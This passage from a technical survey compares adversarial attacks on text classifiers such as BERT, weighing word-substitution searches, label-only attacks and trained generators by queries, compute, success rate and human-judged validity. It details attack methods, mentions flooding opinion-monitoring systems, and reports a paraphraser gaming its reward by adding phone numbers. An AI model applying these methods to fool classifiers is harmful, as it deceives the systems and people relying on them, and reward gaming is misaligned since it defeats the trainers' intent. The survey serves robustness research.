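| Greedy with ranking | Ranks the words once, then tries all substitutes for one word after another | *W* · *T* | 47 |
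| Plain greedy | Tries every substitute at every unedited position, keeps the best text and repeats | *W*² · *T* | 465 |
| Beam search | Does the same from each of the *b* best texts so far | *b* · *W*² · *T* | 2,600 |
| Genetic algorithm | Edits one word in each of *p* texts, then combines the more successful texts | *g* · *p* · *T* | up to 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | Tries every swap in each of *p* texts, picks one, and mixes in parts of the best texts found | *g* · *p* · *W* · *T* | up to 192,000 |

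TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues released in 2019, is a widely used example of greedy search with ranking. It ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, replaces them with synonyms in that order, and discards candidates that are too different from the original, as measured by a sentence encoder.

PWWS also ranks the words first, but its score depends on each word's best synonym, so it has to try every synonym of every word before its first edit. Plain greedy search tests the same swaps in its first round, then tests the remaining ones again after each edit. FGPM compares synonyms without these queries by estimating the effect of each one from a single gradient.

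### What more queries buy

Papers that introduced a new search method often changed the permitted substitutes at the same time, so a higher success rate could have come from either change. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects in *Searching for a Search Method*. They gave every search method the same substitutes and the same rules for preserving meaning, and let each method change a word at most once.

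The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with substitutes from counter-fitted GloVe embeddings. The last column covers only reviews on which every method succeeded.

| Search method | Average queries | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 61 | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Ranking by gradient | 55 | 33.2% | 6.2% |
| Ranking by deletion | 189 | 33.7% | 6.9% |
| PWWS | 259 | 35.3% | 4.4% |
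| Plain greedy | 810 | 39.5% | 3.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 5,098 | 37.6% | 5.1% |
| Beam of eight | 5,546 | 42.7% | 3.2% |
| Particle swarm | 20,279 | 47.2% | 6.6% |

The random-order result is surprisingly good next to the 1.5% for blind typos. Random order picks positions blindly, but unlike the typo method, it tests every permitted synonym at each position, keeps the best and continues until the label changes or no words remain. Much of an attack's effectiveness therefore seems to depend on choosing the edit and when to stop, and less on choosing the position.

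Deletion ranking takes 128 more queries than random order. An average Yelp review is close to 128 words long, so the ranking uses about one query per word and saves few queries later. It does make the attack succeed somewhat more often and change fewer words. An attacker with gradients gets most of that benefit from one backward pass.

Search methods that succeed more often need many more queries for each additional success. On 1,000 reviews, deletion ranking succeeds on 337 and uses about 64,000 queries in total. Plain greedy search succeeds on 395 and uses about 320,000, or about 4,400 queries for each additional success. Moving from greedy search to a beam of eight takes about 64,000 queries per additional success, and moving from the beam to the particle swarm takes about 160,000.

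The true query counts are higher, because Yoo and colleagues averaged only over successful attacks. A failed attack usually runs until it has nothing left to try. The number of queries per attempt in the formula for usable texts should include these failures, which make up two thirds of the attempts with deletion ranking.

Extra queries can also produce better texts. Plain greedy search changes half as many words as deletion ranking, which matters if human readers have to agree with the original label. The particle swarm, however, uses 25 times as many queries as plain greedy search and changes nearly twice as many words. Yoo and colleagues had no human judges, so the number of changed words is only an indirect sign of validity.

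The best search method depends on the length of the text. When the task was to judge whether one short sentence follows from another, plain greedy search needed seven queries per success and deletion ranking needed 22, because there were so few permitted substitutes that trying them all took fewer queries than ranking the words. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranking for longer texts. They found little reason to use the genetic algorithm, which made more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

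The choice of substitutes had a larger effect than any of these methods. When Yoo and colleagues took substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by their units of meaning, the success rate of deletion ranking on the same reviews rose from 33.7% to 91.9%, while the average number of queries rose from 189 to 364. A looser rule for choosing substitutes also admits more words that could change the meaning, so an attack may look fast simply because its word list is more permissive.

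### Reusing answers from earlier texts

All the attacks described so far treat each new text separately. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reuses results from earlier texts. It records how much each swap lowered the victim model's confidence. When the same word comes up again, it queries only the swaps that have done significantly better than a reference swap in a statistical test. Lv and colleagues report that this avoids 32.6% of queries on average.

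The saving applies only to testing substitutes, since the attack still ranks the words by deletion. In the 48-query example, testing takes 15 queries, so even removing all of them would save less than a third. With 50 substitutes per word, testing for three edits would take 150 queries and ranking would still take only 32, so the possible saving is much larger. The method saves nothing on the first texts because the record is empty, so it suits an attacker with a large batch.

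Other researchers have trained a separate model to predict which words matter. It needs training only once and replaces the ranking queries. Lv and colleagues warn that the model's performance may depend on the choice of training texts.

### Work that the query count leaves out

A query count includes only calls to the victim model. Yoo and colleagues also ran a part-of-speech tagger and either a sentence encoder or BERTScore, which compares two texts using the word vectors of a BERT-like model. These checks filter the candidates before they reach the victim. If they reject nine candidates out of ten, the attack runs the checking model ten times for each query.

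How much the similarity checks slow an attack depends on the victim model. An encoder with 100 million parameters uses about 40 billion FLOPs to process a 200-word text, assuming one token per word. The small CNN from the previous section uses about 0.14 billion, so one similarity check takes nearly 300 times as much arithmetic as one query, and halving the number of queries would hardly shorten the attack. Against a large model on a remote server, the checks may add little to the total time.

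Some newer attacks shift work away from the victim model. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes one random swap at a time and scores the result with a sentence encoder, a grammar checker and GPT-2 before deciding whether to query the victim. Even the smallest GPT-2 has slightly more parameters than the standard BERT, so running it takes at least as much arithmetic as the query it may prevent. Rejected swaps don't add to the query count, however long the checks take. This makes sense if queries cost money or could expose the attacker, but it doesn't make the attack fast.

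### When the victim returns only a label

Greedy search relies on confidence scores, but many services return only a label. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so ranking words by the effect of deleting them reveals very little. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) credits Maheshwary and colleagues with the first label-only attack on text, a genetic algorithm from 2021, and describes query efficiency as the central aim in designing such attacks.

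Most label-only attacks start by replacing random words with random synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly. They then restore original words wherever the label stays wrong without the substitution, and use the remaining queries to find closer synonyms. The random start largely determines whether the attack succeeds, while the later queries improve the quality of the text.

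The methods differ mainly in how they improve the text. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a direction in embedding space from the labels. HQA-Attack tries one synonym to find a promising direction instead of testing the whole list. LBA keeps count of the positions where changes have flipped the label and proposes changes there more often. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to a word it has already changed.

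Guo and colleagues, a different group from the one behind GBDA, tested these methods against BERT. They based the query budgets on the average number of queries TextFooler needs when it has access to confidence scores. All the label-only attacks used the same random start, so they had the same success rate.

| Dataset (average words) | TextFooler's average queries | Smallest budget | TextFooler's success at that budget | Label-only success | Words changed by LBA |
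|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (20) | 110 | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| AG's News (43) | 255 | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% |
| Yelp (152) | 406 | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Long film reviews (215) | 733 | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% |

The attacks with less information succeed far more often, but their success rates are not directly comparable with TextFooler's because the search spaces differ. TextFooler starts from the original text, uses its first queries for ranking and rejects substitutes that change the meaning too much. An attack with a random start can change much more of the text. Yoo and colleagues criticised the same mismatch in earlier work.

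The extra freedom affects the texts. With 50 queries per short film review, the older label-only attacks changed between 22% and 31% of the words. LBA changed only 14%, but its substitutes can be bizarre, such as "top buttocks" for "top notch" in one restaurant review.

Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label texts from the middle budget. For LBA's short film reviews, with 100 queries each, the volunteers' answers matched the original label in 70.4% of cases. The attack's success rate was 93.6%, so one usable text takes 100 ÷ (0.936 × 0.704), or about 152 queries. For long reviews, with 700 queries each, it takes about 870. Guo and colleagues don't report how well the volunteers did on the original reviews, so some of the mismatches may come from reviews that were ambiguous to begin with.

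*PivotAttack*, which also appeared in 2026, reports much lower success rates for the same methods. With 100 queries per short film review against BERT, LeapAttack succeeds in 37.6% of cases and TextHoaxer in 37.0%, whereas Guo and colleagues report 93.6% for both with the same budget and type of victim. The number of changed words probably explains most of the difference. Successful texts in *PivotAttack* differ from the originals in about 5% of their words, compared with about 17% in the tests by Guo and colleagues. *PivotAttack* limits how much of a text an attack may change, while Guo and colleagues mention no such limit.

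PivotAttack starts from the original text. It looks for a small group of words that keep the label stable as long as they stay in place, then attacks those words. To find them, it masks the other words at random and counts how often the label stays the same. This search may take up to 80 of the 100 queries. On short film reviews, the attack's success rate is 47.5% against BERT and 50.6% against an LSTM. Choosing the group at random lowered success against the LSTM only to 46%, so the search adds less than five percentage points there, even though it can use most of the queries.

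*SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that even the best of these methods need too many queries for real applications. It uses a transfer-based attack instead, preparing texts on other models in the hope that they also mislead the victim model.

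## Generative models: training first, cheap texts afterwards

Gradient and substitution attacks largely start again with every new text, whereas a generative attack trains a network once and reuses it. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) did this for film reviews in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*. After one to three hours of training, their generator produced an adversarial text in 0.014 seconds without querying the victim model.

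### Three losses that pull against each other

The victim is a small CNN that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE) with two recurrent networks. The encoder compresses a review into a short vector *z*, and the decoder writes a review from *z*. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the vector, and the program then draws *z* = μ + σ · ε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The VAE is "conditional" because the decoder also receives a vector that stands for "positive" or "negative", which lets the attacker choose the class of the text.

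Ren and colleagues trained the generator to minimise the sum of three losses:

*L*(joint) = *L*(VAE) + φ · *L*(adv) + Σ *L*(disc, *k*)

The first loss keeps the generator writing reviews at all. For an original review *x*, it is

*L*(VAE) = −log *p*(*x* | *z*) + α · KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

The first part is low when the decoder gives the original review a high probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and is low when the encoder's vectors are distributed like standard normal noise. Without this second part, the encoder could place the reviews at isolated points, and a random *z* between them would decode to nonsense. Decoders of this kind also tend to predict each word only from the words before it, without using *z*. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 to 1 and hid some of the input words from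 the decoder during training.

The second loss pushes the victim towards the wrong class. If *y*ₜ is that class and *x′* the generated text, then

*L*(adv) = −log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x′*)

where *P* is the victim's probability. The weight φ determines how much this counts compared with the other losses.

The easiest way to make the victim output "negative" is to write a negative review, which would not be adversarial. The third loss is there to prevent this. For each class *k*, a small network called a discriminator estimates the probability *D*ₖ that a text is a real review of that class. Averaged over real reviews *x* and generated reviews *x′*, the loss is

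*L*(disc, *k*) = log *D*ₖ(*x*) + log(1 − *D*ₖ(*x′*))

The discriminators train to raise this value and the generator to lower it, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN). Each class has its own discriminator, so a text that should be positive has to resemble real positive reviews. A single discriminator for all reviews would accept a negative review in place of a positive one, since both look real.

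### Passing gradients through a choice of words

To reduce the second loss, the training program has to calculate how the victim's output would change if the decoder's parameters changed slightly. But the decoder computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary and picks the most probable one. If the probability of "good" is 0.6 and that of "fine" rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the decoder still picks "good" and the victim receives the same text. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the program can't use it to adjust the parameters.

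The Gumbel-softmax, which Guo and colleagues later used in GBDA, replaces the choice with a mixture. If *o*ₖ is the decoder's probability for word *k*, the word's weight in the mixture is

*õ*ₖ = exp((log *o*ₖ + *g*ₖ) / *t*) ÷ Σⱼ exp((log *o*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ) / *t*)

where the *g* values are random noise and a lower temperature *t* concentrates the weight on one word. As in GBDA, the victim receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, so the gradient can pass back into the decoder.

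The attacker needs white-box access during training because every step includes a backward pass through the victim model. Ren and colleagues kept that model's parameters fixed and trained a separate network, which can then handle any number of texts. GBDA runs a similar optimisation, but it adjusts a table of probabilities for a single text.

The generator still depends partly on the victim model. If the operator retrains the victim, the generator may become less effective, and the attacker would need the victim's new parameters to train the generator again. Ren and colleagues tested one type of victim on one task, so their results don't show how well the texts would work against a different model.

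### Rewriting a review and writing a new one

The trained generator can work in two ways. To rewrite a review, the attacker uses the encoder to turn it into *z*, and the decoder generates a new version with the same intended class. To generate one from scratch, the attacker skips the encoder, draws a random *z* and chooses a class.

When rewriting, the generator misled the victim on 87.1% of short reviews and 92.8% of long ones, compared with 85.1% and 90.5% for TextBugger. This small lead is weak evidence that the generator is better, because the two methods were probably tested on separately trained CNNs, which could easily differ by a few points. The 85.1% and the figures for random typos match, to the decimal, those that Li and colleagues published for their own CNN, so Ren and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the attacks again. The settings are also unclear, since the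 results tables give φ as 5 and the text gives it as 9.

The generator can change a text heavily. In one negative review, it changed "read the novel" to "love the book" and "liked" to "loved". A reader still takes the review as negative because it ends by saying the film "sucks". Ren and colleagues report human judgements only for texts written from scratch, so the validity of the rewritten texts is unknown.

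A text written from scratch has no original to compare it with, so it counts as adversarial if a human reader assigns it to the chosen class and the victim model assigns it to another.

The two modes suit different attackers. Rewriting needs a labelled original for every text. The short-review training set contains about 8,500 reviews, so rewriting each one once at a success rate of 87.1% would yield about 7,400 adversarial texts. Writing from scratch has no such limit, but the attacker can choose only the class of a text, not its content. That is enough for flooding a system that monitors public opinion, which is the use Ren and colleagues have in mind, but not for spam that has to advertise a particular product.

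### How many of the texts are usable

A plain VAE, trained without the other two losses, misled the victim with 10.3% of its short reviews and 20.1% of its long ones. Some of these reviews probably didn't belong to the class the VAE was meant to generate. Raising φ increased the success rate and made the texts less fluent.

Ren and colleagues then trained the full system with and without the discriminators. The table's last column is calculated from their success and validity rates.

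| Reviews | Discriminators | Success rate | Validity | Fluency score (lower is better) | Usable share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | 90.2% | 75% | 2.79 | 65–75% |
| Short | No | 94.1% | 15% | 7.32 | 9–15% |
| Long | Yes | 93.9% | 73% | 2.88 | 67–73% |
| Long | No | 94.3% | 12% | 7.41 | 6–12% |

The usable share is a range because Ren and colleagues checked 100 random texts per setting but did not make clear whether these included texts that had failed to mislead the victim. If 90.2% of the texts mislead the victim and a human reader would assign 75% to the right class, between 65.2% and 75% do both.

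For short reviews, one usable text takes about 1.3 to 1.5 attempts with the discriminators and 7 to 11 without them. The version without them has the higher success rate, but Ren and colleagues explain that it succeeds by simply adding words such as "bad" to a supposedly positive review, which changes the reader's judgement as well as the victim model's classification. With a sample of 100 texts, the uncertainty around the 75% is about eight percentage points, far too little to account for the difference.

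The fluency difference is larger than it looks, because Ren and colleagues' formula for perplexity leaves out the usual exponential. If they used natural logarithms, their scores of 2.79 and 7.32 correspond to ordinary perplexities of about 16 and 1,500. A perplexity of 16 means that predicting the next word is about as uncertain as choosing among 16 equally likely words.

Generating more texts is useful only if they differ. Ren and colleagues generated a million texts and split them into four-word sequences. On average, fewer than 18% of a text's sequences also occurred in the training reviews, so the generator was not just copying. They counted a text as unique if no other generated text contained 80% or more of its sequences. Over 70% were unique, so up to 300,000 were near-duplicates. The share of unique texts can only fall as the collection grows, because each new text may match an old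 one.

Most of the generated texts may also exploit the same weakness in the classifier, despite their different wording. When Ren and colleagues added 4,000 generated short reviews to the classifier's training data, its accuracy on other generated reviews rose from 0% to over 90%, while its accuracy on real reviews stayed about the same. Those other reviews came from the same generator, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would resist other attacks, or a generator trained against its new version.

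### Why generation is more than one pass

Ren and colleagues say generation is fast because a batch of texts "just requires one feed-forward". It does avoid optimisation and gradients, but the decoder writes one word at a time because each word depends on the ones before it. A 216-word review therefore takes almost seven times as many steps as a 32-word one. The decoder also uses beam search, which extends several partial texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones.

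Generating a text can take more arithmetic than searching for one. Suppose the decoder's state has 512 numbers, the vocabulary has 20,000 words and the beam holds five partial texts. Scoring the whole vocabulary once takes about 10 million multiplications, so a 32-word review takes 32 × 5 × 10 million, or 1.6 billion. White-box TextBugger needs about 17 passes through the victim model for a review of that length. If the victim is a small CNN that uses 360,000 multiplications per word, those passes take about 0.2 billion multiplications, an eighth of the generator's total, not counting TextBugger's similarity checks.

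Against a transformer with 100 million parameters, the same 17 passes take about 54 billion multiplications, over thirty times as many as the generator needs. The computation a generator saves therefore depends mainly on the size of the victim model, which doesn't affect how much computation the generator needs after training.

Against a small victim model, any time the generator saves must come mainly from writing many reviews in parallel. A search can also process many texts at once, but between rounds it has to build new candidates, filter them and compare the results, and some texts need more rounds than others. Against a remote victim, the generator also avoids network delays and request limits.

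An attacker who sends no queries doesn't know which texts worked. Checking takes one query per text, or about 1.1 per success at a success rate of 90.2%, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds that a search needs.

### Other generators that need the victim only in training

Xu and colleagues built another generator in 2021. They call it a "grey-box" attack because it needs the victim model's parameters during training but not afterwards. It also uses an autoencoder and the Gumbel-softmax, but it has no discriminators and only rewrites existing texts. Training rewards it for reproducing the original words, keeping the average word embedding similar, and misleading a fixed classifier.

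Xu and colleagues worked mostly on preserving the sentiment of the review. In an early version, two annotators agreed with the original label on only 12% of a small sample. Training the generator to push the victim model just across the class boundary, for example to 60% confidence in the wrong class instead of 100%, raised agreement to 46%. Counter-fitted embeddings, which keep antonyms apart, then raised it to 64%. Adding a copying mechanism, which rewrote only the most important words and copied the rest, raised it to 68%.

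The copying mechanism requires a step that isn't obvious from the name "grey-box". It ranks words by the attention weights of an LSTM classifier, one of the three that Xu and colleagues used as victims, so each new review has to pass through that classifier before the generator can start. An attacker who kept a copy of the classifier from training can do this without sending queries, but the pass still adds computation.

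Xu and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds per text, a tenth of HotFlip's time, at a setting where the LSTM's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 77.1%. Only about one attempt in five succeeds at that setting, so a success takes about 0.15 seconds. They had tuned all the attacks to a similar, low success rate to compare the quality of the texts. Crowd workers found that the generator preserved the sentiment better than HotFlip and TextFooler did, but that TextFooler's texts read more naturally. The generator's texts transferred poorly to a BERT classifier, which still labelled 92.6% of them correctly, compared with 97.0% of the originals. Attacking a new model would therefore probably require training a new generator.

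A generator can also be trained without white-box access to the victim. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, used reinforcement learning, in which the generator writes a text, receives a score and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. The score combines the fall in the victim's confidence with two measures of similarity to the original. Because the generator learns from the score alone, no gradient has to pass through the victim or through the choice of words. However, the attacker has to query the victim during training.

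Vijayaraghavan and Roy first trained the generator on 5 million pairs of paraphrases with added misspellings. At this stage it lowered a CNN's accuracy on long film reviews by 38%. Reinforcement learning increased the reduction to 79%, with accuracy falling from 89.95% to 18.5%. On news items the reduction was 72%. When crowd workers labelled 100 successful texts, 94.6% of their answers matched the original label. Since the workers saw only successful texts, multiplying 79% by 94.6% gives the share of attempts on film reviews that produced a usable text, about 75%. This is at the top of the range for the generator by Ren and colleagues, and the method reached it without access to the victim's gradients.

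### Generating many candidates and filtering them

A generator that produces one text per original has only one chance to fool the victim model. Later designs often generate dozens of candidates, which are then tested on the victim model to find the ones that succeed, so these attacks require queries again.

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with T5, a language model already trained to paraphrase, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. A paraphrase earned a reward for lowering the victim's confidence, but only if it passed every check. For example, a second model had to classify it as acceptable English, and a third had to put the probability that it contradicted the original below 20%. A penalty kept the model close to the original paraphraser.

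For each original, the trained model writes 48 paraphrases and the attacker queries the victim with all of them. The attack succeeds if at least one paraphrase passes the checks and changes the label. The table shows the results on film reviews of up to 32 tokens, with the same checks for every attack. The last column divides the queries by the success rate, which assumes that failed searches take as many queries as successful ones.

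| Attack | Success rate | Queries per original | Queries per original misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 77 |
| IGA | 86.9% | 512 | 589 |
| Most successful search | 93.9% | 976 | 1,039 |
| Paraphraser before fine-tuning | 30.6% | 48 | 157 |
| Fine-tuned paraphraser, best run | 85.5% | 48 | 56 |

The comparison with TextFooler is less clear-cut than it looks from the figures of 85.5% against 67.7%. Roth and colleagues trained the model three times from different random starting points and reported the run that did best on separate validation data. For the same setting, the text of their paper gives a success rate of 61.9%, which may be an average over the three runs. At that rate the paraphraser needs about 78 queries per misclassified original, nearly the same as TextFooler. On a third dataset, where they averaged the three runs, the paraphraser reached 95.8% with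 48 queries, and a search with 32 queries reached 88.5%.

The paraphraser has a larger advantage in the number of successful texts it produces. On film reviews, an average of 19.6 of its 48 candidates succeeded, or one for every 2.4 queries, while each search returned at most one text. But the successful texts can be very similar. For one sentence about falling sales, these versions differ mainly in a capital letter, a missing "the" or whether "59.9 million" is cut to "59".

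That last edit also changes a fact, and the human check suggests that such problems are common. In a small sample of financial news, 59% of the fine-tuned model's texts kept their original label, compared with 50% for the most successful search. The paraphraser before fine-tuning always kept the label but rarely misled the victim. During training, the model also earned rewards without paraphrasing, for example by adding phone numbers or turning "fails to hit" into "fails to fail to hit". Roth and colleagues had to adjust the reward repeatedly, which is part of the one-time effort but isn't included in a count of training hours.

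### Matching two vocabularies

The same team, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, tried gradients instead of rewards in *XVD* (2024). This meant dealing with a problem that Ren's and Xu's groups had avoided, because a pretrained victim usually has a different vocabulary from the generator. T5 has 32,100 tokens and BERT-like models have 30,522, and the two lists don't correspond. The Gumbel-softmax produces weights over the generator's vocabulary, so they must be translated into weights over the victim's vocabulary before they can be used to average the victim's embeddings.

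Roth and colleagues translate them with a large table *M*, which has a row for each generator token and a column for each victim token. If *P* contains the generator's weights and *E* the victim's embeddings, the victim receives

*W* = *P* · *M* · *E*

About 11,000 tokens have an exact counterpart. Most of the others break into several victim tokens, which the table weights equally. This keeps the gradient intact but makes training less realistic. If a word corresponds to three victim tokens, the victim receives one blended vector during training but three separate tokens in the real attack. In a small test, the attack's validated success rate was 44% against a victim that shared T5's vocabulary, and 39% and 28% against two that used another vocabulary. Roth and colleagues note that the similarity between generator and victim might also explain this difference.

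A validated success must change the label and pass automatic checks of similarity, fluency and contradiction. XVD had the highest validated success rate in 7 of 12 combinations of dataset and victim model, and BERT-Attack did in the other 5. XVD changed the label in at least 80% of cases in every combination, but its validated success rate ranged from 14% to 87%. The comparison may favour XVD, because its training objective used similarity and contradiction models much like those in the checks.

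XVD produces several candidates for each original and uses the victim model's outputs to choose among them, so it still needs to query that model. Roth and colleagues found that its advantage was a steady running time of under a second per text on every dataset. BERT-Attack took 0.36 seconds per text on short questions, where it may have been faster than XVD, but 25.2 seconds on tweets, where suitable substitutes were harder to find.

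### Generative models inside a search

Some attacks use a generative model but still search separately for every text. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN to turn random vectors into sentences, and a second network, the inverter, to find the vector for a given sentence. Training uses no information about the victim. To attack a sentence, the program finds its vector, makes 100 copies with small random changes, decodes them into sentences and queries the victim with each one. If no label changes, it increases the size of the changes by 0.01 and tries another 100.

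Against three classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, the adversarial sentences were on average 0.12, 0.14 and 0.26 away from the originals. Reaching those distances in steps of 0.01 would take roughly 1,200 to 2,600 queries, for sentences of at most ten words. Zhao and colleagues say this search takes a lot of computation. Their other version, which starts with a wide search range and narrows it, was about four times as fast. Even a quarter of those queries is more than many substitution attacks need for much longer texts.

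The texts were often poor as well. In one example, the premise was that a man walks among large trees, and the program changed "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". The classifier's answer changed from "neutral" to "contradiction", which is arguably correct for the new sentence. In Roth and colleagues' *XVD* comparison, the method changed the label in 35% to 84% of cases, but its validated success rate was 0.00 in all 12 combinations.

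Better language models improve the texts but don't remove the search. *GLARE* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-2 to replace whole phrases, but first ranks the phrases by masking each one and querying the victim. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a BERT-based model with reinforcement learning to propose replacements that suit a particular victim, but still ranks the words by deletion and tests the proposals one by one. Training shortens the search, and on sentence-pair tasks the victim's accuracy falls to about 2% within 20 queries. This count excludes the queries made in training. Chen and colleagues consider that a minor concern because they train against models that are cheap to run offline, but an attacker who can reach the victim only through a paid service would have to include them.

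*CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes XARELLO, which applies a similar idea to misinformation detectors. XARELLO tunes a language model on the successes and failures of its earlier attacks so that later attacks need fewer queries.

Current language models can also write paraphrases without any training by the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) tested three of them on rewriting true and deceptive statements so that a classifier would confuse the two. Each statement went through up to ten rewrites, and the prompt included the earlier attempts and the classifier's feedback. This method avoids training but takes up to ten runs of a large model per text, and the runs must be sequential because each one uses the classifier's response to the previous rewrite.

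### No victim at all, but hundreds of gradient steps

An attack can also avoid the victim model completely and still be slow. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) trains a substitute classifier for the same task on different data. The classifier is GPT-2 with one additional layer of about 1,000 parameters, and only this layer needs training. Preparation therefore takes much less computation than for CT-GAT, an earlier generator with 406 million trainable parameters. CT-GAT also requires 1.5 million adversarial texts as training data, which other attacks have to produce first.

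Q-FAKER needs little compute for training but more for each text. It keeps the first half of the original and lets GPT-2 write the rest. Before each new token, it adjusts GPT-2's internal state with ten gradient steps that push the substitute classifier towards a wrong answer. Writing 50 tokens therefore takes 500 sequential gradient steps for every text.

The success rate depends on the task. Q-FAKER misled detectors of sensitive information in 54.6% and 43.3% of cases on two datasets, but spam filters in only 5.1% and 0.7%. At 0.7%, one success takes about 140 attempts. Na and colleagues report much lower rates for the substitution attacks, several of which never succeeded on these datasets, but they limited every attack to ten queries. That is too few for DeepWordBug or TextFooler to rank the words of a typical text. Keeping half of the original text also doesn't guarantee that its meaning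 survives, since the new half may say something quite different.

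## The published timings side by side, and how many texts justify training a generator

Ren and colleagues timed their generator against two older attacks, the gradient method FGSM with a nearest-neighbour search and the substitution method TextBugger. The times in the table are averages over 1,000 texts. The last column shows these times divided by the success rate on short film reviews, assuming that the 1,000 texts include failed attempts.

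| Method | Time per text | Success rate, short reviews | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with nearest-neighbour search | 0.7 s | 25.7% | 2.7 s |
| TextBugger | 0.05 s | 85.1% | 0.059 s |
| Trained generator | 0.014 s | 87.1% | 0.016 s |

Per text, the generator is 50 times as fast as FGSM and 3.6 times as fast as TextBugger. If only successful texts are counted, it is about 170 times as fast as FGSM, because three out of four FGSM attempts fail. The comparison with TextBugger hardly changes, because TextBugger succeeds almost as often as the generator. These figures exclude training, which took about one hour on short reviews and three hours on long ones.

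### What the timings leave out

Ren and colleagues don't report the hardware, the batch size or which set of reviews they used for these times. They also don't say whether the 1,000 texts were attempts or successes. If they were successes, the first column already gives the time per success, and FGSM needs 0.7 seconds instead of 2.7. If the times come from the short reviews, the texts were probably attempts, because that test set has only about 1,070 texts and FGSM would succeed on about 270 of them. The test set of long reviews has 25,000 texts, so its size doesn't show which they were.

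Ren and colleagues probably copied the baseline success rates from *TextBugger*, since all eight match to the decimal. That paper gives no times for white-box attacks, so they presumably timed FGSM and TextBugger themselves. The last column therefore probably divides their times by the success rates published in *TextBugger*. If the versions they timed had different success rates, the times per success are off by the same factor.

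It is also unclear which methods were timed on batches of texts. The decoder writes one word after another, so 0.014 seconds allows about 0.4 milliseconds per word for a 32-word review but only 0.065 milliseconds for a 216-word one. Each word takes many small operations on the graphics card, and merely starting one operation takes roughly 0.01 milliseconds, so the generator could hardly write long reviews one at a time at this speed. If the timings cover long reviews, they must be averages over batches. Ren and colleagues mention batches when they explain the generator's speed, but they don't say whether FGSM and TextBugger also processed many texts at once.

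### Timings that conflict with the table

*TextBugger* reports that its white-box attack generates hundreds of adversarial texts per second when the victim model runs offline. At two hundred per second, each text would take 0.005 seconds, which is nearly three times as fast as the generator and ten times as fast as the TextBugger timing in the table.

This is a passing remark to explain why there are no white-box times, and it doesn't specify the victim or the length of the texts. The closest measurements in *TextBugger* are for the black-box version against fastText, Facebook's small classifier. It took 0.01 seconds for a short review and 0.03 for a long one, on a server with a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The white-box version needs about 17 passes through the victim for a short review, compared with 48 for the black-box version. If the time fell in proportion, 0.01 seconds would become about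 0.0035, or 280 texts per second. So the claim is plausible for short texts and a very small victim, though the time spent on other work, such as the similarity checks, would not fall with the number of passes.

Ren and colleagues chose FGSM because they considered it the fastest gradient method. But FGPM, which Wang and colleagues released later in 2020, took only 0.04 seconds per news item against a CNN. That is over 17 times as fast as the FGSM timing and slightly faster than the TextBugger timing. FGPM's speed varied with the victim model and the texts. On 200 questions from Yahoo! Answers, it took 26 seconds against the CNN and 199 seconds against a bidirectional recurrent network. The second timing is about a second per text, which is slower than the FGSM timing.

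### Fifteen attacks on the same victim

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison of FGSM, TextBugger and a generator trained against the victim on equal terms. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020), a toolkit with 15 attacks from all three families, comes closest. It reports each attack's average time per attacked text against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The table shows nine of the attacks, and its last column divides the single-process time by the success rate.

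| Attack | Family | Success rate | Queries | Time, one process | Time, two processes | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | Gradient | 43% | 2 | 0.08 s | – | 0.19 s |
| GAN | Generative | 41% | 2 | 0.60 s | 2.00 s | 1.5 s |
| DeepWordBug | Substitution | 46% | 22 | 0.97 s | 0.62 s | 2.1 s |
| BERT-Attack | Substitution | 87% | 52 | 2.38 s | 1.57 s | 2.7 s |
| HotFlip | Gradient | 47% | 105 | 2.77 s | 1.82 s | 5.9 s |
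| SCPN | Generative | 68% | 11 | 3.58 s | 2.30 s | 5.3 s |
| TextFooler | Substitution | 90% | 131 | 5.75 s | 3.25 s | 6.4 s |
| TextBugger | Substitution | 25% | 150 | 8.49 s | 4.37 s | 34 s |
| FD | Gradient | 16% | 11 | 34.57 s | 28.36 s | 216 s |

The fastest and the slowest methods in the table are both gradient methods, so the families can't be divided into fast and slow ones. SCPN, which paraphrases texts without any information about the victim model, takes longer than two of the substitution attacks.

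UAT is fast for much the same reason as a trained generator. It uses gradients to find one change that works on many texts, then applies that change to each new text. The 0.08 seconds probably exclude most of the initial search, which would hardly be possible with two queries per text. A gradient method can therefore also require initial search time that is spread over many texts.

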